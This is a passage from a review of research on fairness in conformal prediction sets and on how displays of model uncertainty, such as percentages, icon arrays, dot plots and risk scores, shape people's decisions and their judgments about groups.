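Results for the newer methods are mixed, even if one accepts the stand-ins. Clustering by answer was fairer than shared sets for biographies and income, but not for photographs or speech. Liu and colleagues report that a smaller gap in set size between groups went with a more equal benefit in all four tasks, but in their published income figures the correlation is only about 0.03. Group-wise sets had four times the size gap of shared sets on that task, but a slightly more equal benefit. The sets of limited size were nearly identical in size across groups and no fairer than the shared sets.

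The measure also gives a perfect score to sets that help nobody. Group-wise sets raised accuracy on the income task only from 14.7% to 14.9%, while shared sets raised it to 20.4%. For biographies, the fairer method was worse for both groups:

| Sets given to the language model | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Unequal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 77.6% | – |
| Clustered by answer | 81.0% | 78.5% | 1.6% |
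| Calibrated on everyone | 82.6% | 78.9% | 6.9% |
| Calibrated by group | 83.0% | 79.1% | 8.1% |

An employer who chose the method with the most equal benefit would make more mistakes about both women and men. In the speech task, by contrast, replacing shared sets with group-wise ones raised accuracy from 45% to 51% for women but lowered it from 44% to 39% for men. The human trials look more like the speech task, since in every task at least one group did worse with group-wise sets. A report on fairness should therefore give each group's accuracy with and without the sets, as well as the ratio between the gains.

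### Average set sizes can point the wrong way

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, a study that again includes Cresswell and Belbahri, show that a group can have shorter sets overall and longer ones in every occupation. Suppose these are the average set sizes in a biography task:

| | Easy occupation | Hard occupation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2 (80% of women) | 3.2 (20%) | 1.6 |
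| Men | 1.0 (20% of men) | 3.0 (80%) | 2.6 |

An employer who equalised the overall averages would lengthen the women's sets, although women already have the longer sets in both occupations. Gao and colleagues found many such reversals in American census data when they compared women and men with the same level of education. They then reweighted the data so that the model's predictions for women and men had a similar profile. When the model predicted occupations, strong reversals fell from between 69 and 94 a year to at most one, so most had come from differences in the make-up of the groups.

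Equal coverage can hide the same kind of problem. In the biography data, calibrating by gender still left a coverage gap of 16 percentage points between women and men in one occupation. Gao and colleagues reduced the widest gap to 9 points. They raised the scores of the better-covered gender in an occupation, lowered those of the other, and then recalibrated so that each gender kept its 90% guarantee. Average set size hardly changed. The gain is limited because, if a group's total coverage stays the same, raising it in one occupation means lowering it in another. Gao and colleagues did not test whether anyone makes better decisions with the adjusted sets.

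### When equal coverage is the better goal

No independent team seems to have repeated the trials with people. Other researchers have mostly responded by proposing different rules for building the sets. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the trials as a reason to look beyond groups, and adjusts the scores so that a person's set depends less on her protected attribute. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) had already proposed equal coverage among people with the same outcome, which generally conflicts with equal coverage for whole groups. *FedCF* (2025) describes a framework that keeps the coverage gap below a chosen limit instead of closing it, which could avoid some of the longest sets. All these rules apply to coverage or the sets themselves, so they may not lead to fairer decisions.

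Equal coverage is still used, and *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls it a "pragmatic compromise" because coverage for every individual cannot be achieved. The case for it is stronger when people act on the whole set. Participants in the trials had to choose one answer, so a long set was of little use to them. A doctor may instead order a test for every disease in the set. A patient's illness then goes untested exactly when the set omits it, so equal coverage means that illnesses go untested at the same rate in each group.

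In the earlier hospital example, shared sets would miss the illness in 5% of group A and 25% of group B, while group-wise sets would miss it in 10% of each. With group-wise sets, patients in group B would need four tests instead of two. The extra tests are a burden, but if the disease is deadly and the tests are cheap, most of these patients would probably prefer the longer set.

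## How should uncertainty be shown, and does it change how people judge groups?

Prediction sets, percentages, charts and words such as "likely" are all ways to show people how unsure a model is. Readers misunderstand all of them to some extent, so a calibrated estimate can still lead to a bad decision. If readers misunderstand estimates for one group more often than for another, decisions can be unequal even when the model is equally accurate for both.

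### Why correct numbers mislead

Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2010 survey by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero of people in Germany and the United States. About 20% could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Almost 30% could not pick the largest of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

Suppose patients must choose between two equally effective treatments, one with a 5% risk of complications and one with a 10% risk. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B can't tell which number is larger and choose at random, then 5% of group A and 15% of group B will pick the riskier treatment, even though the hospital gave everyone the same correct information. Here the harm falls on the people who misread the numbers, but when a doctor or loan officer misreads them, it falls on the patient or applicant.

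Even people comfortable with numbers make systematic mistakes. Some think 10 in 100 is a higher risk than 1 in 10, or that 9/11 is smaller than 10/13, although it is larger. People also prefer a treatment described as having an 80% chance of survival to one described as having a 20% chance of death. Bhatt and colleagues recommend stating both outcomes and giving every ratio the same denominator, preferably a power of ten.

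People also tend to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. Zhang and Maloney, whose work the review cites, found that the distortion is regular when one measures it in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\gamma\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+(1-\gamma)\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},$$

where $p$ is the true probability, $\pi$ is the one the person perceives, $p_0$ is the point at which the two agree, and $\gamma$ is below 1 for this kind of distortion. Suppose a model is 99% sure about a patient from a well-documented group and 70% sure about one from a poorly documented group. With $\gamma=0.7$ and $p_0=0.5$, a doctor perceives these as about 96% and 64%. The model is 30 times as likely to be wrong about the second patient, but to the doctor it seems only about nine times as likely. If she has time for only a few second opinions, she may spend too many of them on the first group.

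### Words, frequencies and icons

Words like "very likely" require no arithmetic, but people interpret them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but Budescu and co-authors found that readers took it to mean about 60%. A patient who hears that a lump is "very likely" harmless may worry much more than the estimate justifies. Categories work better with published definitions, as in GRADE, a four-level scale for the quality of medical evidence. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving the number as well as the word where possible.

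A frequency expresses a risk as a count, such as "2 out of every 100 patients". The reviewed research doesn't settle whether people understand this better than "2%". But people tend to see the same risk as higher when it is given as a frequency, so a hospital that uses percentages in one leaflet and frequencies in another could lead patients with equal risks to different choices.

An icon array shows a frequency as a picture, for example 100 small figures with two coloured. Readers see the denominator as well as the numerator, which helps them avoid mistakes about ratios. A pie chart also shows the whole, but people compare its slices less accurately than they compare bars.

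### Showing a whole distribution

Many predictions are quantities, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. A single probability can't describe the uncertainty about a quantity, so the display has to show a range or a distribution.

The simplest option is an error bar, a line that spans a range such as two to eleven days. It is easy to read but ambiguous, because authors use the same line for a standard deviation, a confidence interval or a prediction interval. It can also draw too much attention to the values inside it. Histograms and density plots show the full distribution, but untrained readers often read the height of a bar or curve as a value instead of a frequency.

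Kay and co-authors developed quantile dot plots to avoid this mistake. Each plot divides the distribution into equally likely parts and draws one dot for each part. With 20 dots, each stands for 5%, so if three lie beyond ten days, the patient has a 15% chance of staying longer. In their experiment, people estimated probabilities more accurately from these plots than from density plots.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar's hypothetical outcome plots are animations that show one random draw per frame, so viewers learn the uncertainty by watching how much the result changes. People compared two or three quantities more accurately with these plots than with error bars or violin plots, which are mirrored density plots. But viewers have to watch many frames and keep count in their heads.

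Later studies made the displays harder to rank. Hofman and co-authors found that animated draws tended to reduce errors when lay people estimated the size of an effect. But Kale and co-authors found that the best display for judging an effect may not be the best for making a decision. A designer who tests only whether readers can estimate a number correctly could choose a chart that leads to worse decisions.

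Researchers know even less about how to show the two kinds of uncertainty separately. A loan officer who sees only "50%" for both Ana and Beth can't tell that Ana's case is noisy while Beth's has too few precedents. One proposed chart has a separate curve for each plausible model. The width of the curves shows aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between them show epistemic uncertainty. When Bhatt and colleagues wrote their review, nobody knew how well this chart worked in practice.

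### Charts of averages and stereotypes

A chart of group averages can make it seem that the average describes everyone in the group. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, tested whether this encourages stereotyping. They showed American online workers a chart in which groups differed in wages, household income, test scores or life expectancy. Participants then rated possible explanations from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Some explanations were personal (group A works harder than group D) and others were external (group A works in more expensive restaurants). The charts contained no evidence for either kind.

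| Participants | Chart that hides or understates the spread | Chart that shows the spread | Extra agreement with personal explanations under the first chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 329 | Bars for averages | One dot per person | 7.1 points |
| 434 | Dots for averages | Prediction intervals | 7.3 points |
| The same 434 | Dots for averages | One dot per person | 5.1 points (not significant) |
| 281 | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | 5.1 points |

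A fourth experiment, with 266 people, found no difference between charts with equal and unequal numbers of dots per group.

The last row of the table compares two kinds of error bar that look alike. Suppose two groups of 300 people have average incomes of $50,000 and $45,000, and incomes in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20,000.

| | Higher-earning group | Lower-earning group |
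|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 47,700 to 52,300 | 42,700 to 47,300 |
| 95% prediction interval for one person | 10,800 to 89,200 | 5,800 to 84,200 |

A random member of the lower-earning group would earn more than a random member of the higher-earning group 43% of the time. The groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which could wrongly suggest that everyone in the higher-earning group earns more. An animated plot would show this, because the lower-earning group would have the higher earnings in 43 of every 100 frames.

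Holder and Xiong found small effects, at most a third of a standard deviation. With every chart, participants agreed more with external explanations than with personal ones, by 13 to 16 points. It is unclear whether the charts affected personal explanations in particular. The effect on personal explanations was significantly larger than the effect on external ones only in the first experiment. The difference fell just short of significance in the second, and there was no clear difference in the third. Some participants may have agreed more with any explanation when the chart made the groups look clearly separate.

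In the first experiment, half the charts labelled the groups by race and half by letters. Participants agreed less with both kinds of explanation when they saw racial labels, perhaps because they didn't want to appear prejudiced. The later experiments used only letters, so they show how people explain differences between imaginary groups.

No other team seems to have repeated the experiments directly. *Seeing Identity in Data* (Talkad Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov, 2025) studied a related question by showing each of 720 people a chart of mass-shooting victims, with small human figures representing the dead and one racial group highlighted. People reacted modestly more negatively when the highlighted group was their own. The experiment measured emotion, not how people explain differences between groups, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier results.

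A confidence interval in an audit shows how certain the auditor is about a gap between groups, but lay readers may mistake it for the spread of individuals within each group. It is safer to label the interval clearly and add a second chart that shows how much the individuals in the two groups overlap.

### The same risk score, different defendants

People who use a risk score also see other facts about the person, which may affect how much weight they give the score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this with 554 online participants. Each read short profiles of 25 American defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of being arrested or missing a court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that did not use race or gender, though the profiles included both.

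| Who made the prediction | Average accuracy reward (maximum 1) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score made people more accurate, but they would have done better by simply copying it. To measure its influence on predictions about a defendant, Green and Chen used

$$I=\frac{t-c}{r-c},$$

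where $r$ is the score, $c$ is the average estimate of people who didn't see it, and $t$ is the average estimate of people who did. If these are 40%, 30% and 37%, the influence is 0.7.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. These higher scores raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that was not statistically significant.

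Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants than for white defendants (30% of predictions compared with 22%), and below it less often (29% compared with 37%). Race did not predict these deviations once Green and Chen accounted for features such as age and criminal record. Participants seem to have counted long criminal records twice, since the score already included them.

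This does not mean that the score widened the racial gap in errors. For both groups, seeing the score moved people's false positive rate about 39% of the way from their unaided rate to the score's own. But the rate among people who saw the score was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

Participants who were more confident did worse, and participants' ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how it performed on the cases they saw. Each participant saw only 25 cases, so they had little chance to notice a difference in error rates. A judge who sees more cases might do better, but these results weaken the argument that a human in charge will notice when a score is unfair.

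### Can better advice reduce the gap?

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a system that gives people advice only when it predicts the advice will help. People who used it had smaller racial gaps in false positive and false negative rates than the algorithm alone, even though they could see defendants' race, which was not an input to the algorithm. For Black defendants, they made fewer false positives but more false negatives than the algorithm.

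*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) showed that leaving protected characteristics out of a prediction can fail to reduce gaps between groups in the resulting human decisions, and may even widen them. In a laboratory experiment, predictions that took gender into account reduced the average gender gap. For instance, a person who underestimates women may lower a gender-blind prediction for a woman, but has less reason to do so if the prediction already accounts for gender.

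Results from lay participants may not carry over to professionals. Child-welfare workers, for example, have used their own information about families to reduce the disparities that a risk score alone would have produced. Seeing a risk score may also make people care more about avoiding risk and less about a defendant's liberty, which can widen a racial gap even if the predictions become more accurate.

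### Does showing uncertainty improve reliance?

A display of uncertainty should lead people to follow a model when it is probably right and to question it when it may be wrong. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested this with 50 lay people, who judged whether 15 skin marks were cancerous. Participants gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change their minds. The model classified 12 of the 15 marks correctly. Participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the model's help.

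Each participant saw one of four displays. The last column covers cases in which the person had been right and the model was wrong.

| Display | Did people follow the model more when it was more confident? | Share who switched to the model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | No | 44% |
| Uncalibrated percentage | No | 50% |
| Calibrated percentage | No | 61% |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes | 57% |

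Only the frequency display led people to take the model's confidence into account, and none of the displays clearly reduced the number who accepted wrong advice. Each percentage in the last column comes from about 20 decisions, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

One of the model's mistakes helps explain why understanding its confidence was not enough. The model called one cancer benign with an uncalibrated confidence of 94%, although 86% of participants had initially recognised it as cancer. Someone who has learned to follow confident advice is more likely to accept such a mistake. When a model's confident mistakes fall mainly on one group, as they did in some of the earlier experiments on withheld predictions, a clearer display of confidence could make people trust the model most when it is harming that group.

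The result for frequencies also depends on an unusual wording. For an image with a calibrated confidence of 72%, participants read that the model would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. But a model with a fixed threshold would give the same answer for all 100 images with that score and be right about 72 of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary frequency, such as "right in 72 of 100 similar cases", would have the same effect.

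Numeracy mattered here as well, since participants who described themselves as more familiar with probability and statistics were more likely to adopt the model's answer when they disagreed with it. The participants were mostly young and well educated, so the differences may be larger among ordinary patients. Cao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which stating a model's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50% on a yes/no question, which is no better than a coin toss.

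### Trust is a poor measure of success

Designers sometimes leave uncertainty out because they fear it will reduce trust, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that specialists were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, whereas in earlier studies prediction intervals increased confidence. Adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly help. However, the specialists' confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so their lower confidence was not a sign of worse decisions.

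*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes a weather study in which forecasts with intervals led people to take better precautions and did not reduce their trust. It adds that few experiments have measured how showing uncertainty affects trust in maps, and that some equated trust with willingness to use a forecast again.

*The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) argues against measuring a chart's success by people's trust or confidence, because these measures can favour charts that hide uncertainty. If a forecast is unreliable, a chart that shows its uncertainty should make people trust the forecast less. Bhatt and colleagues likewise want people's trust to match what a model can do. A hospital could test this by checking, for each group of patients, whether doctors follow correct predictions more often than wrong ones.

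### Do people think an uncertain model is unfair?

Bhatt and colleagues left open how information about uncertainty affects people's view of a model's fairness. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked the closely related question of how learning about predictive multiplicity affects that view. They told 358 American adults that two equally good models can disagree about the same person. Each participant rated a model's fairness before and after learning that a second model disagreed with it. The model performed one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers.

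On average, the ratings did not change significantly. Participants' confidence that the outcomes would be good and fair fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and their willingness to say that using the model was appropriate rose by 0.13 points.

They did care how the disagreement was resolved. Choosing between pairs of solutions, they picked a human expert 80% of the time that option was offered, and a random choice only 28% of the time. They also disliked the usual practice of ignoring the disagreement and using one model. They preferred a human more strongly when more was at stake. These preferences are a practical obstacle to the lotteries that some philosophers and computer scientists recommend.

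These preferences don't show that a human would be fairer. Participants didn't learn how often the expert was wrong, and passing cases to a doctor can widen the gap in error rates between groups if the doctor is less accurate for one of them. They also didn't learn whether the models disagreed about them personally, which might have changed how fair they thought the system was.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, varied what people knew about the cause of a gap. Their 85 participants, most of whom knew some machine learning, read about a cancer model for two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible joint models:

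| | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, they preferred a joint model that was equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that kept the difference. This is surprising because a joint model with 88% accuracy for both groups would help race B without harming race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original accuracies as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that one model could reach 88% for both groups.

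The amount of training data also affected participants' judgments. If the group with better results had less data, participants usually rated keeping the difference as significantly fairer than removing it. If that group had more data, participants had no clear preference. They seemed more willing to accept a gap that came from a harder task than one that might come from a lack of data. This resembles the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although participants weren't given those terms.

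The sample limits how far these results apply. Of 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others who answered too quickly or inconsistently. The experiment also doesn't show how participants would react to a model that was openly less certain about one group, because they rated accuracy.

Presentation can influence such judgments. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) asked people to choose between a fair model and more profitable alternatives. One experiment compared eight written descriptions and, separately, four styles of bar chart. The paper concluded that visual design affects trust and perceived bias, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey that tests a single format. A hospital therefore needs to measure a model's fairness directly, even if the people using it believe it is fair.

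### What to ask users first

Bhatt and colleagues advise designers to study the people who will use an estimate before deciding how to show it. Early research should identify the problem those people need to solve, and later research should test whether the design solves it, ideally during their normal work. They cite a medical tool that did well in the laboratory but that clinicians rejected. The clinicians saw little need for it, didn't trust its output and found it hard to use where they worked.

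In the breast-cancer example, the users are doctors, patients and members of a board that reviews doctors' decisions across hospitals. A designer should ask doctors which decision the estimate could change, how much time they have to read it and how well they know statistics. If the model gives a 95% interval for cancer stage, the interval may include early cancer for many healthy women, so doctors might start to ignore the model. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a narrower interval, covering the middle 50% of the probability, might work better.

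A patient has different needs, so the designer should ask what she has to decide and how comfortable she is with numbers, and then check whether she can explain her risk in her own words. The designer could reasonably start by testing an icon array that shows how many women like her have cancer and how many don't.

The review board compares many cases, so the designer should ask whether its members want to compare doctors, hospitals or groups of patients. If they compare groups, they need to see how certain each difference between groups is and how much individual patients vary within each group, and a bar chart of averages shows neither.

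Tests of a display should include enough people from each group it will affect. If 95% of younger patients but only 70% of older ones can state their risk correctly after reading a leaflet, the hospital needs a better leaflet, even if the overall result looks good because most of its patients are young.
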